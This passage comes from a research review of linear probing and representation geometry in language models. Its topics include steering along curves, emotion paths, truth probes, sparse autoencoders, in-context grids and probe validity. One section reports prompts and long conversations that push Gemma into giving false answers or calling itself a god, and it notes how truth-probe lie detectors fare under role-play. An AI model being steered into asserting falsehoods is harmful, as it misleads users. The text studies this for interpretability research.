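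A cross-time test can be misleading because a probe trained to distinguish one pair of means works only on nearby pairs. A probe trained to tell 300 from 350 before the switch would work poorly after it, even if the curve had not moved, because the activations would be on a different part of the curve. A fair test has to compare the same values at both times.

### Steering along the curve

If the activations for different means lie on a curve, a straight line between two of them leaves the curve. Sarfati and colleagues tested whether this matters by steering the final-layer activations for a mean of 300 towards those for 700. Halfway along the straight line between the two average activations, the predictions had a mean of about 500, but their spread was much larger than 100. The spread stayed much closer to 100 when the steering followed a smooth curve fitted through the average activations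 for the intermediate means. Steering along a single probe direction also widened the spread. Changing the direction along the whole family of probes kept the spread roughly constant, but only for means between 300 and 500.

The widening is less obvious than it sounds. At the final layer, the model's scores are a linear function of the activation, apart from a rescaling, so the midpoint gives roughly the average of the two sets of scores. For exact normal distributions with spread σ, the scores are −(x − 300)²/2σ² and −(x − 700)²/2σ², and their average is

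−(x − 500)²/2σ² − constant

This is a normal distribution with mean 500 and the same spread. The extra width must therefore come from the model's distributions deviating from normal, probably far from the mean. Steering at the final layer also can't show whether the model computes with the curve, because no layers follow.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison for weekdays, months, letters and ages, at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. Their prompts were questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They fitted a smooth curve through the average activation for each answer and moved along it in 50 steps. As they moved from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. When they moved in a straight line instead, probability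 jumped between days that are not neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

This is close to the test needed after the plots of weekdays, but part of the result follows from the method. The curve passes through the average activation for Tuesday, which predictably makes the model answer "Tuesday". The smooth change between the averages is more informative, as is a comparison of distances. For each pair of answers, Wurgaft and colleagues measured the distance between the model's output probabilities along a curve fitted to those outputs, and compared it with the distance between the activations.

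| Concept | Correlation with distance along the activation curve | Correlation with straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The curve therefore describes the outputs better than straight lines do. All the prompts were short questions, so the experiment does not test whether the curve would be in the same place late in a long text.

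### Emotions in stories

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) looked for movement along a fixed shape in ordinary language. They gave Llama-3.1-8B short stories and, after every sentence, asked it to rate the story so far from 0 to 10 for happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. In one story, the happiness rating drops when the hero falls into a hole, sadness rises when he finds frightened creatures trapped further down, and both changes reverse when he rescues them.

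The researchers also saved the activation at the last token of each sentence, in runs without the questions. Linear probes at layer 9 predicted the ratings for new stories with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same probes worked for early and late sentences, but this pooled result has the same weakness as the pooled map for the triangle. The error is also hard to judge without knowing how much the ratings vary. It was only slightly higher, at 0.11, for a set of arbitrary concepts the researchers included as a contrast.

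To draw each story as a path, they made a map of the emotions. They took the 1,000 sentences with the highest ratings for each emotion, at most three from any story, and reduced their activations to a few dimensions with PCA or UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together. Then they placed the activations from each story on this map. The distances between emotions correlated at 0.92 with those on a similar map of the ratings, which closely matched human judgments of how pleasant and how intense each emotion is.

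Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds*, a plain-language account of this work, describes the results as "meandering paths along the manifold of emotions". But the method assumes that the manifold is fixed. The researchers fitted one map to sentences from all parts of the stories, and it assigns every activation a place. If the model's representation of sadness changed between the opening and the ending, each story would still trace a path, and the change in representation could look like a change in mood. A better test would fit the map to opening sentences only, then check whether closing sentences with the same ratings land in the same places.

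The steering results give some evidence that the outputs depend on how the emotions are arranged. Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness, and distances on the map partly predicted such side effects (r = 0.65). The steering experiments did not compare early sentences with late ones either.

### Shapes that pooling creates

Pooling across times can even produce a shape that the model does not have. Jerpelea (2026) demonstrated this in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, using a hidden variable he designed. He had Gemma 2 2B write 400,000 short documents while he steered it along one of eight unrelated SAE directions at a time. Each direction stayed active for an average of about 20 tokens before he switched to one of its two neighbours on an imaginary ring. He then trained a new, small transformer on the documents alone.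 A linear map from its activations identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal reader who knew the ring and the writer's exact probabilities.

Jerpelea averaged the small model's activations for each of the eight states, and PCA placed the averages in a ring in the correct order. But this ring could just reflect the recent past. Just after a switch from state 2 to state 3, the activations may still contain traces of state 2. The average for state 3 then includes a little of states 2 and 4, the only states that can come before it, which makes neighbouring averages more similar. Similarity between neighbours is enough for PCA to produce a circle, as in the example of seven items on a ring.

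When he used only the tokens before the first switch in each document, which could carry no traces of earlier states, the ring disappeared from the top two PCA directions, but a weaker one remained in other directions. A circle fitted to the eight averages accounted for 38% of their variance, and the true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 orders. In a control model trained on text where any state could follow any other, the true order did not fit notably better than the others. The model seems to have a real ring, but in different directions from the one in the first plot. Because the tokens used were mostly early ones, this test cannot show whether the ring stays in the same place later in a document.

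The curves for means and spreads avoid this problem because Sarfati and colleagues fitted them to lists whose distribution never changed. The map of emotions doesn't avoid it, since many of its sentences come from the middle of a story, where traces of an earlier mood could make emotions that often follow each other appear closer together on the map.

### Averaging over generated tokens

Averaging activations over time can also help researchers recover what a model represents. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, gave Qwen3-14B picture captions, asked it to imagine each scene, and saved the final-layer activations for the 128 tokens it wrote in reply. They then measured whether captions with similar activations belonged to pictures that a vision model also represented as similar. The average over all 128 tokens scored 0.410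 and matched the vision model's similarities better than the activation at any single token. The average over the prompt's tokens scored 0.184, no better than the best single prompt token.

The result is evidence against a code for the scene that reverses partway through the reply, because the two halves would have cancelled out in the average. It does not rule out a code that moves to new, perpendicular directions, because the average would then contain every version of the code, and two similar scenes would still have similar averages. Wang and colleagues conclude that different tokens carry complementary information about the scene. If so, the last token does not fully summarize what came before.

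The score for each token also changed in a regular way during the reply, as the model moved from a general opening to repeating the caption, recalling facts and describing the scene. When the researchers inserted the phrase "Let me recall what I know" at the start of a reply, the score jumped before the model had written anything about the scene. Averaging the score over the whole reply hides these changes.

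## Directions whose meaning changes within a conversation

A model's representation of a story should change as the story does, but a probe for factual truth should give the same results at the start and end of a conversation, because settled facts stay the same. Lampinen and colleagues found conversations in which such a probe reversed on some questions, scoring false answers as more factual than true ones. Details of the method help to distinguish between several possible explanations for this result.

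### A direction for factuality

Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open chat model that Google released in 2025. The researchers had a language model write yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. This made "yes" and "no" correct equally often, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting the word "Yes". They gave Gemma each question twice, once with each answer filled in as Gemma's reply, and saved the activation at the answer token. They then trained a linear probe to predict from these activations whether the answer was true.

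To follow the probe through a conversation, they computed a margin:

margin = Σ [s(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − s(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Here, s is the probe's score, w·h + b, for question qᵢ with the true answer aᵢ⁺ or the false answer aᵢ⁻. The margin is positive when true answers score higher overall and negative when false ones do. If a question's true answer scores 2 and its false answer scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If a long conversation then lowers every score by 4, the two answers score −2 and −5, and the question still adds 3. An overall shift in the activations can push scores across the probe's threshold, but it cannot make a positive margin negative.

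### Opposite day

The first test used a prompt of only three turns. The user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model agrees, and two example questions then get false answers, including that all the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica. After this prompt, the margin for held-out science questions was negative, and a probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way.

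So the probe had not isolated truth. Chat models learn to answer correctly, so in an ordinary conversation the true answer is also the expected one, and a probe can succeed by detecting either property. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelled by the real facts. A direction that reverses under that prompt cannot fit both sets, so training has to find one that does not reverse. They used this more robust probe in their main experiments.

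### Two conversations

The researchers then replayed two existing conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. One, published by Shanahan and Singler, is about the model's consciousness. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras, the energy centres of some Indian traditions, and eventually calls itself a god. Lampinen and colleagues included the second conversation because the right answers are less ambiguous than the answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

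In both conversations, the margin changed little for general questions but became negative for questions on the conversation's topic. The same happened when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, repeating the user's messages as closely as they could. The effect appeared about a third of the way through the layers, as soon as the probe could read factuality reliably, and persisted in later layers.

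The general questions are stable partly because of how the researchers chose the layer for the probe. They based the choice in part on how well the probe performed on held-out general questions within the test conversations, which favours layers where the representation of general facts stays stable. But general questions kept a higher margin than topical ones in every layer they examined, so the choice of layer does not explain the contrast between the two.

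Gemma's own answers changed along with the probe's scores. The table shows how many it got right.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

In both conversations, the margin reversed on the same questions that Gemma started to get wrong, so these results alone don't show whether the direction represents truth or whatever the model would answer. The question sets may also have been small. For example, all three percentages for consciousness are multiples of 1/22, which fits a set of 22 questions.

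### Arguments, stories and model size

In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, and the margin swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. The margin could also recover after a long drift. When the researchers extended the chakras conversation with an exchange in which the user asks for a review and the model criticizes its earlier replies, the margin for chakra questions rose most of the way back to zero. Unexpectedly, the margin for general questions fell, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

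Stories changed the margin much less than the conversations did. It hardly changed after Gemma had apparently written a story about a civilization inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model named Gemma. Unusual claims in the text are therefore not enough to reverse the margin.

Gemma 3 12B showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4B version showed little change. Larger models may adapt more to context, or the smallest may process long conversations poorly. Qwen3 14B also showed a reversal on opposite day. The researchers could not test it on the consciousness conversation because it answered only 52.2% of those questions correctly even without a conversation.

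Steering could also have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. For this experiment, the researchers fitted a direction at the token before the answer, where it predicted whether the answer would be "Yes" or "No". With no earlier conversation, adding this direction made Gemma more likely to say yes to questions about chakras, but after the chakras conversation, it made Gemma more likely to say no. The effect on questions about consciousness was similar before and after that conversation.

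These steering results do not establish that Gemma uses the factuality direction, which Lampinen and colleagues had fitted at a different token. They acknowledge this, and add that they tested only a few conversations and concepts and did not find the mechanism behind the changes.

### What the direction might track

The general questions rule out the possibility that the direction for truth turned around during the conversation, like the rotating code described earlier. If it had, the same probe would also have given low scores to true answers to general questions. The direction seems to have stayed fixed while the activations for answers about chakras crossed from one side to the other. The dispute is about which property the direction encodes.

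The direction may encode what the model represents as true, in which case the conversation changed what the model represents as true on some topics. Other work suggests this can happen. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites an experiment by Sarkar and colleagues in which two language models worked together, and an assertion by one could shift the other's linear representation of whether a statement was true.

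Lampinen and colleagues lean towards a different account, in which representations follow the role the model is playing. This would explain why the margin swung during the argument and why stories had little effect. Models do seem to represent roles. In the three models studied in Anthropic's *assistant axis*, the direction that accounted for the most variation between characters measured how much each character resembled the trained assistant. If Lampinen and colleagues are right, the factuality direction has a stable meaning, something like "what the current speaker holds to be true", just as Othello-GPT has a stable code for "mine" and "the opponent's".

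The argument is weaker evidence for this account than it looks, because the role Gemma was playing was presumably also the one that had just spoken. A direction representing agreement with the latest message would have shifted in the same way.

The researchers have to add a user's question to measure the margin, and they acknowledge that this question may also change the result. After a long exchange about consciousness, "Do you experience qualia?" may push the model further into its role. The probe would then describe the model's state after the question, which could differ from its state during the conversation.

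Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found that role-play does not always reverse a truth probe's output. They instructed Llama 3.3 70B to play 15 characters, including Charles Darwin, and it identified itself as the character every time they asked. They then used the probe to score false claims that the character would have believed, such as that a luminiferous ether transmits light, and false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected. The role lowered the scores of the believed claims less than those of the rejected claims, but the probe still classified the believed claims as false.

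The direction that separated these two kinds of false claim was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine similarity −0.003). So Llama appears to have one direction for truth that is mostly unaffected by the role and another for what the character would endorse. Lampinen and colleagues' probe, trained on answers in the model's own voice, may have combined the two. However, Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they placed the claims in the model's reply instead of the user's message, so the difference between the studies may instead come from the models or the long conversations.

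The token a probe reads can matter as much as the role. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that a standard truth probe scored about 0.6, close to chance, on characters who contradict the facts. Reading the token that ends the message, instead of the last token of the statement, raised the score to about 0.9. The best probe was also trained on questions that forced the model to give the opposite answer, much like the opposite-day examples. A researcher who tried only the last token of the statement might have concluded that the role changed the meaning of the direction.

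### Comparing directions with and without context

A more direct approach is to fit a direction in each context and measure the angle between the directions. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) did this in *How Context Shapes Truth* with four open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. They instructed each model to support or refute a statement, with or without a relevant passage, and saved the activation just before the first word of the reply. For each statement, they subtracted the activation for the false reply from the activation for the true one to get a "truth vector".

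The vectors with and without the passage were nearly perpendicular in early layers and much closer in direction in middle layers. In later layers, the angle between them levelled off or grew again. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it.

However, this method cannot separate a statement's truth from the instruction to support or refute it. The vector points from "refute" to "support" for a true statement and from "support" to "refute" for a false one. Changing a statement's label from true to false would reverse both of its vectors but leave the angle between them the same. The angle therefore measures how a passage changes the difference between supporting and refuting a statement. Noise also pushes the angle towards 90 degrees, because random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular.

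Two other studies suggest that the largest changes come early in a conversation. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) fitted a separate direction for agreement at every turn of a discussion, and found that the directions became more alike as it went on. In *Don't Ask* (2026), probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity drifted most between the first two turns. When instructions called for one extreme or the other, the probes still distinguished the two in turns 2 to 10, with a significant difference in 31 of 32 combinations of model and concept. The gap between the extremes narrowed from 3.2 to 2.4 standard deviations for interest and from 2.5 to 1.9 for impulsivity. If this pattern is general, an empty prompt is a poor choice for fitting a probe, because it differs most from the rest of the conversation.

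Irrelevant context can also move activations along a direction. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tested three probing methods on four models and found that text with no bearing on a sentence's truth still had a sizeable effect on the score the probes gave that sentence. Some of the movement in a conversation may therefore be unrelated to beliefs or roles.

### Statistics that change with position

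Lubana and colleagues studied how activations change over ordinary text, without choosing a property to probe. As mentioned earlier, they found that intrinsic dimension rises with token position. Their estimate comes from pairs of activations, h and h′, taken at the same position in different texts and rescaled to length 1:

dimension = 1 / average of (h·h′)²

If the activations spread evenly over k perpendicular directions, the average is 1/k, so the formula gives k.

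They also found that an activation's similarity to those 5 to 20 tokens earlier depends on where in the text it is. Finally, they tested how much of an activation they could rebuild by adding and subtracting multiples of earlier ones. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance. If the variance were spread evenly over all dimensions, 500 random vectors would account for only 22% in Gemma and 12% in Llama. (The variance is far from even, so activations from an unrelated text would do better than that.)

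To check whether position mattered, Lubana and colleagues compared the data with stationary versions. For the dimension estimate, they shuffled the activations within each text, which mixed early and late ones at random and made the estimate nearly constant across positions. For the similarities, they replaced each value with the average for all pairs of tokens the same distance apart. The real activations clearly differed from both versions, so they are not stationary.

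The rise in dimension has several possible causes. One, already mentioned, is that later activations contain more concepts. Another is that a component shared by all texts weakens, which raises the estimate because the formula does not subtract the average activation. If such a component makes up half of each activation's squared length and the rest is unrelated between texts, h·h′ is about 0.5 and the estimated dimension is about 4. If the component's share falls to a fifth, the estimate rises to about 25, even if the model represents nothing new.

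Neither cause requires a change in how the language model encodes any property. Lubana and colleagues justify their estimate with a model in which each concept's direction stays fixed and only its strength varies over time. A probe for one of these concepts could work equally well at every position if the other concepts did not add too much noise.

Conversely, the rotating code would pass both tests for stationarity, even though a probe fitted at one step fails nine steps later. The code has the same dimension at every step, and the similarity between two of its activations depends only on how many steps apart they are. These statistics therefore can't replace a cross-time test with labels.

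### Why SAE training assumes independence over time

Lubana and colleagues' main target is the sparse autoencoder. Over a text of T tokens, the training objective given earlier becomes the sum

Σ ‖hₜ − zₜD‖² + λ Σ R(zₜ)

where zₜ holds the features' strengths at token t, D holds their directions, and R is the sparsity penalty. Minimizing this sum is equivalent to finding the most probable features given the activations. By Bayes' rule,

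P(z | h) ∝ P(h | z) × P(z)

Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, −log P(h | z) − log P(z), plus a constant. If reconstruction errors follow a normal distribution, the first term matches the squared error, up to a scale factor. The second then has to match the penalty, which means

P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

The joint probability is a product of one factor per token, and every factor has the same form. The objective therefore assumes that the features at each token are drawn independently from the same distribution. This implies that the number of active features has the same distribution early and late in a text, which conflicts with the rise in dimension if that rise reflects more concepts.

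This assumption is a starting expectation that data can override. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that SAE features sometimes stay active over long stretches, but the training objective does not reward this.

The fixed direction of each SAE feature, written in the formula as a D with no subscript t, matters more for the stability of codes than independence over time does. Independence over time concerns when features are active, while a fixed D concerns the directions that represent them. A text could have long-lasting topics with fixed directions, or brief topics whose directions change.

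### Temporal Feature Analysis

Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into a part that is predictable from earlier tokens and a part that is new. It works in two steps:

1. An attention mechanism computes a weighted average of the features at earlier tokens, with the current activation setting the weights. Multiplying this average by D gives the predictable part.
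2. An SAE represents whatever remains with a few features from the same D. Only these features have to be sparse, and only they carry the assumption of independence.

The researchers trained it on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B. On web text, its reconstruction error matched that of the best standard SAE (0.139 on a normalized scale), and the predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction by length. In stories, this part was similar for tokens from the same event, while standard SAE features mostly grouped tokens by the word itself. In chats, it separated the user's tokens from the assistant's and traced a much smoother path, with a score of about 2 on a measure of twisting, compared with 25 to 30 for the SAEs.

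Some of the smoothness follows from the method, because a weighted average of many earlier tokens usually changes slowly, whatever the tokens contain. The match with events in stories is better evidence, since the method had no information about where events began and ended. Training was sometimes unstable in Llama models, where the SAE part dominated and the predictable part contributed little until the researchers changed how the SAE part selected features.

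Temporal Feature Analysis drops the independence assumption for the predictable part but keeps the dictionary D fixed, so like a standard SAE, it has trouble with a concept whose direction changes.

### Words that rearrange to match a grid

In the experiments described so far, context changed a score or a statistic. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* that context can also rearrange the representations of ordinary words. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then generated text by moving at random from each word to a neighbouring one, which gave sequences such as "apple bird milk sand". The model, Llama 3.1 8B, saw only the text and had to predict a word next to the last one on the grid.

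At each stage, the researchers averaged each word's activations over the last 50 tokens and applied PCA. With enough context, the 16 averages formed a recognizable grid. In a similar test with words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their usual meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides of the ring in layer 26.

To measure the change without relying on plots, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy,

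E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

where hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar activations. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly, and the researchers took this as a sign that the model learns the grid first and then uses it to predict the next word.

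When the words already had a strong order, the new order did not replace it. The researchers put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order. The first two PCA directions still showed the normal week, and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth. Yet the model predicted the scrambled neighbours well. It seems to have kept a stable code and added a new one alongside it.

However, the third and fourth directions of a normal week can contain a pattern with two waves, as in the earlier example of seven items on a ring. That pattern puts days next to each other if they are three days apart, so Monday falls between Thursday and Friday. If the scrambled ring happened to link such days, it would show up in these directions even without the context. Plotting the same directions before the walk would show whether the ring was already there.

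### Copying as a simpler explanation

The blog post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* accounts for the grid without a learned map. In an induction circuit, an attention head called a previous-token head copies information from each token to the next. A second attention head, the induction head, then finds earlier occurrences of the current word and retrieves the word that followed. In a random walk, that word is always a neighbour of the current one, so the circuit makes valid predictions without representing the grid.

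Park and colleagues had considered a simple form of copying and rejected it because accuracy rose more slowly than copying predicted. But their baseline assumed perfect recall after a word had appeared once or twice. If one appearance is enough, the baseline predicts 98% accuracy after 100 tokens on a grid of 25 words. Real attention heads can be slower and less reliable than this baseline assumes.

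The blog post tested its explanation by disabling heads in Llama 3.1 8B, which normally put about 90% of its probability on valid words.

| Heads disabled | Probability on valid words | Grid in the PCA plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 90% | Clear |
| 32 random heads | about 85% | – |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 40% | Still present |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 30% | Disrupted |

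The model can thus lose much of its accuracy while keeping the grid. If the grid is a by-product of copying, previous-token heads could produce it by mixing each word with its neighbours. For words on a large ring, suppose each starts with its own vector eᵢ, of length 1 and perpendicular to the others, and becomes

eᵢ + ½(eᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ₊₁)

The squared length of the new vector is 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 1.5. Neighbours have a dot product of 1, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.67. Words two steps apart share one neighbour and have a similarity of 0.17, and words further apart have a similarity of 0. Similarity that falls with distance is enough for PCA to produce a ring. In the blog post's equivalent test on the four-by-four grid, a single round of mixing random vectors produced a clear grid.

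As the blog post acknowledges, this explanation does not account for why the grid becomes clear only after many tokens, even though previous-token heads work from the start of the text. A lack of examples to average cannot fully explain the delay, since Park and colleagues always averaged over the last 50 tokens once the text was that long. The real heads also transform the information they copy, and later layers process it further, so one round of mixing is at most part of the explanation.

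It is also unclear how much the model can do with the grid. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) confirms that models form such representations but finds that they often cannot use them flexibly in other tasks. However, Park and colleagues found that changing the activations along the grid's PCA directions affected the model's predictions. In a similar experiment, Lubana and colleagues replaced the predictable part of an activation with that of another word, and the predictions changed as expected for four of nine words.

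Whatever its function, the grid does not show that the code for an individual word has changed. In the blog post's plots, activations for "math" tended to lie between the average for "math" and the average for the previous word, whether that was "plane" or "egg". We would expect this if the model kept a fixed vector for "math" and added some information about the previous word. Training a probe to recognize "math" in ordinary sentences and testing it late in a random walk would show whether the fixed vector is still there.

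## What a successful or failed probe shows

Suppose a linear probe predicts which box the apple is in from the activation at the end of a passage, and is right 95% of the time on new passages. It is tempting to conclude that the model represents the apple's location. That conclusion needs the first four of these premises, and a claim of stability over time also needs the fifth:

1. The probe does better than anyone could without the activations, for example by always guessing the most common box.
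2. The activations therefore contain information about where the apple is.
3. The model worked out the location from the text, and the probe only reads it off.
4. The model uses this information to predict later tokens.
5. The model encodes the location in the same way at other positions.

Testing a probe on held-out examples and comparing it with a good baseline can show whether it predicts a property from the model's activations. If it does, the activations contain information about that property. But this is a weak claim, because an activation contains information about almost everything in the prompt.

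### Some decoder always exists

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token of a decoder-only transformer. "Almost surely" means that if the weights start at random values, the probability of two different prompts giving the same activations is zero, and stays zero through any finite number of ordinary training steps.

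For two prompts s and s′, the proof considers the squared distance between their final activations as a function of the model's weights θ:

D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

All the operations in such a model are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that polynomials and exponentials share. D is therefore real-analytic too, which means it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as x² − 1 is zero at just two points on a line. Finding one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first case. If their last tokens differ, one can switch off everything except the starting vectors. If they differ only earlier, one can make an attention head focus on the first token where they differ. Randomly chosen weights then have zero probability of making D zero, and gradient descent cannot move a region of weights that has volume into a set that has none.

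Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions among 100,000 real prompts, about five billion pairs, and found none in any model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two activations were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last.

The prompt determines which box the apple is in. If the last activation determines the prompt, it also determines the box, so some function gives the right box for every activation. By the same argument, some function gives the number of vowels in the prompt. The theorem even covers an untrained network with random weights, which nobody would say keeps track of apples.

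Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". This is true of their idealized model, but real computers store numbers with limited precision. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits per entry. Specifying one token from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits, so a single activation cannot distinguish all possible prompts of more than about 3,900 tokens. Even when a function that recovers the prompt exists, it may be impossible to find, so *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) counts a model as invertible only if someone can find that function in practice.

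### The same argument in terms of information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, had already reached a similar conclusion about BERT, an older encoder model, by assuming that no two of its activations coincide. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, which measures how much knowing the activation R reduces uncertainty about a property T:

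I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. Processing data cannot add information, so R cannot contain more information about T than S, the sentence it came from. But if R determines S, then S cannot contain more than R either, so the two amounts are equal. A perfect probe would therefore measure how much information sentences contain about the property, and nothing specific to BERT.

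Pimentel and colleagues reverse the usual advice to keep probes simple, and they see no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding it. A probe's average loss in bits is never less than H(T | R), the uncertainty about the label T that remains when the representation R is known. Subtracting the loss from H(T), the total uncertainty about the label, therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information between T and R. The probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound, however complex it is.

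Their own experiments fell short of this ideal. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech as fastText vectors, which ignore context. But with limited training data, their probes extracted less of this information from BERT than from fastText in six of 11 languages.

In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) measure how much information a probe can extract after training on a given number of examples. This quantity can be negative, because a probe on BERT trained on very few examples overfits and does worse than guessing from label frequencies alone. With unlimited examples, the quantity approaches the most that the chosen kind of probe can extract, which for a linear probe may be much less than the full mutual information between the representations and the labels.

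A probe's success is more informative the more easily the probe could have failed. If a linear probe learns the apple's location from 500 passages and then works on passages with new wording, that is good evidence for the third premise. Success with a large network as the probe, trained on millions of similar passages, is much weaker evidence, even if its accuracy is higher.

### Control tasks

Training a probe on arbitrary labels shows how much it can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) did this with ELMo, a 2018 language model, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their main task was to predict each word's part of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing words. They call the difference in accuracy between the two tasks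 selectivity.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the second could have learned almost any labelling of the words.

Layers can also rank differently on selectivity than on accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have had higher accuracy only because the probe could identify the words more easily there.

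Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalizes memorization, even though knowing a language partly means having memorized its words. The prompt-based probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48% on a control task, making it the least selective probe in the comparison by this measure, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random labels are unrelated to the representation. An activation usually reveals which word it belongs to, so a probe that can identify the word only has to learn which label each word was assigned.

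Control tasks are still a standard check, as described in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). For questions about time, though, the control should target position instead of word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for position in probes that predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer. Copying from early positions leads to a correct answer more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone.

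The paper uses two controls. One gives all activations at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by detecting position. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other relationship between activations and labels. All 50 main probes did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the gain averaged 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

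### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Imagine that Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a first block without any help from a probe. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to compress the next one, and so on. With K possible labels and t₁ examples in the first block, the total is

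t₁ × log₂ K + Σ −log₂ p(next block of labels, according to the probe trained on all earlier blocks)

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and each takes one bit to encode until the probe has learned something. If one probe assigns the right answer a probability of 0.95 after the first 100 examples, each later label takes 0.074 bits, and the total is about 167 bits. If a second probe learns nothing until it has seen 500 examples and then does equally well, the total is 537 bits. Both probes reach the same accuracy, but the second had to learn much more from the labels.

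Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real task | Accuracy, control | Bits, real task | Bits, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting vectors) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173,000 | 302,000 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96,000 | 515,000 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115,000 | 717,000 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones, but it needed far more bits to encode the random ones. This measure, called description length, also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. In a related experiment on parts of speech, the probe scored 97.8% on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% when the weights above the starting vectors were random, but the random version needed about 50% more bits.

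The method could also make the cross-time test more sensitive. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob labels for position 600, and Bob already has a probe trained at position 6. The old probe saves most of the bits needed to learn the code if the code is the same at both positions, but none if it has rotated by 90 degrees.

None of these measures shows that the model uses what the probe finds. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer of Qwen2.5-3B recovered the right candidate from the text on 74% of the questions where the model chose the wrong one, compared with 2% by chance.

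### When "absent" is almost always right

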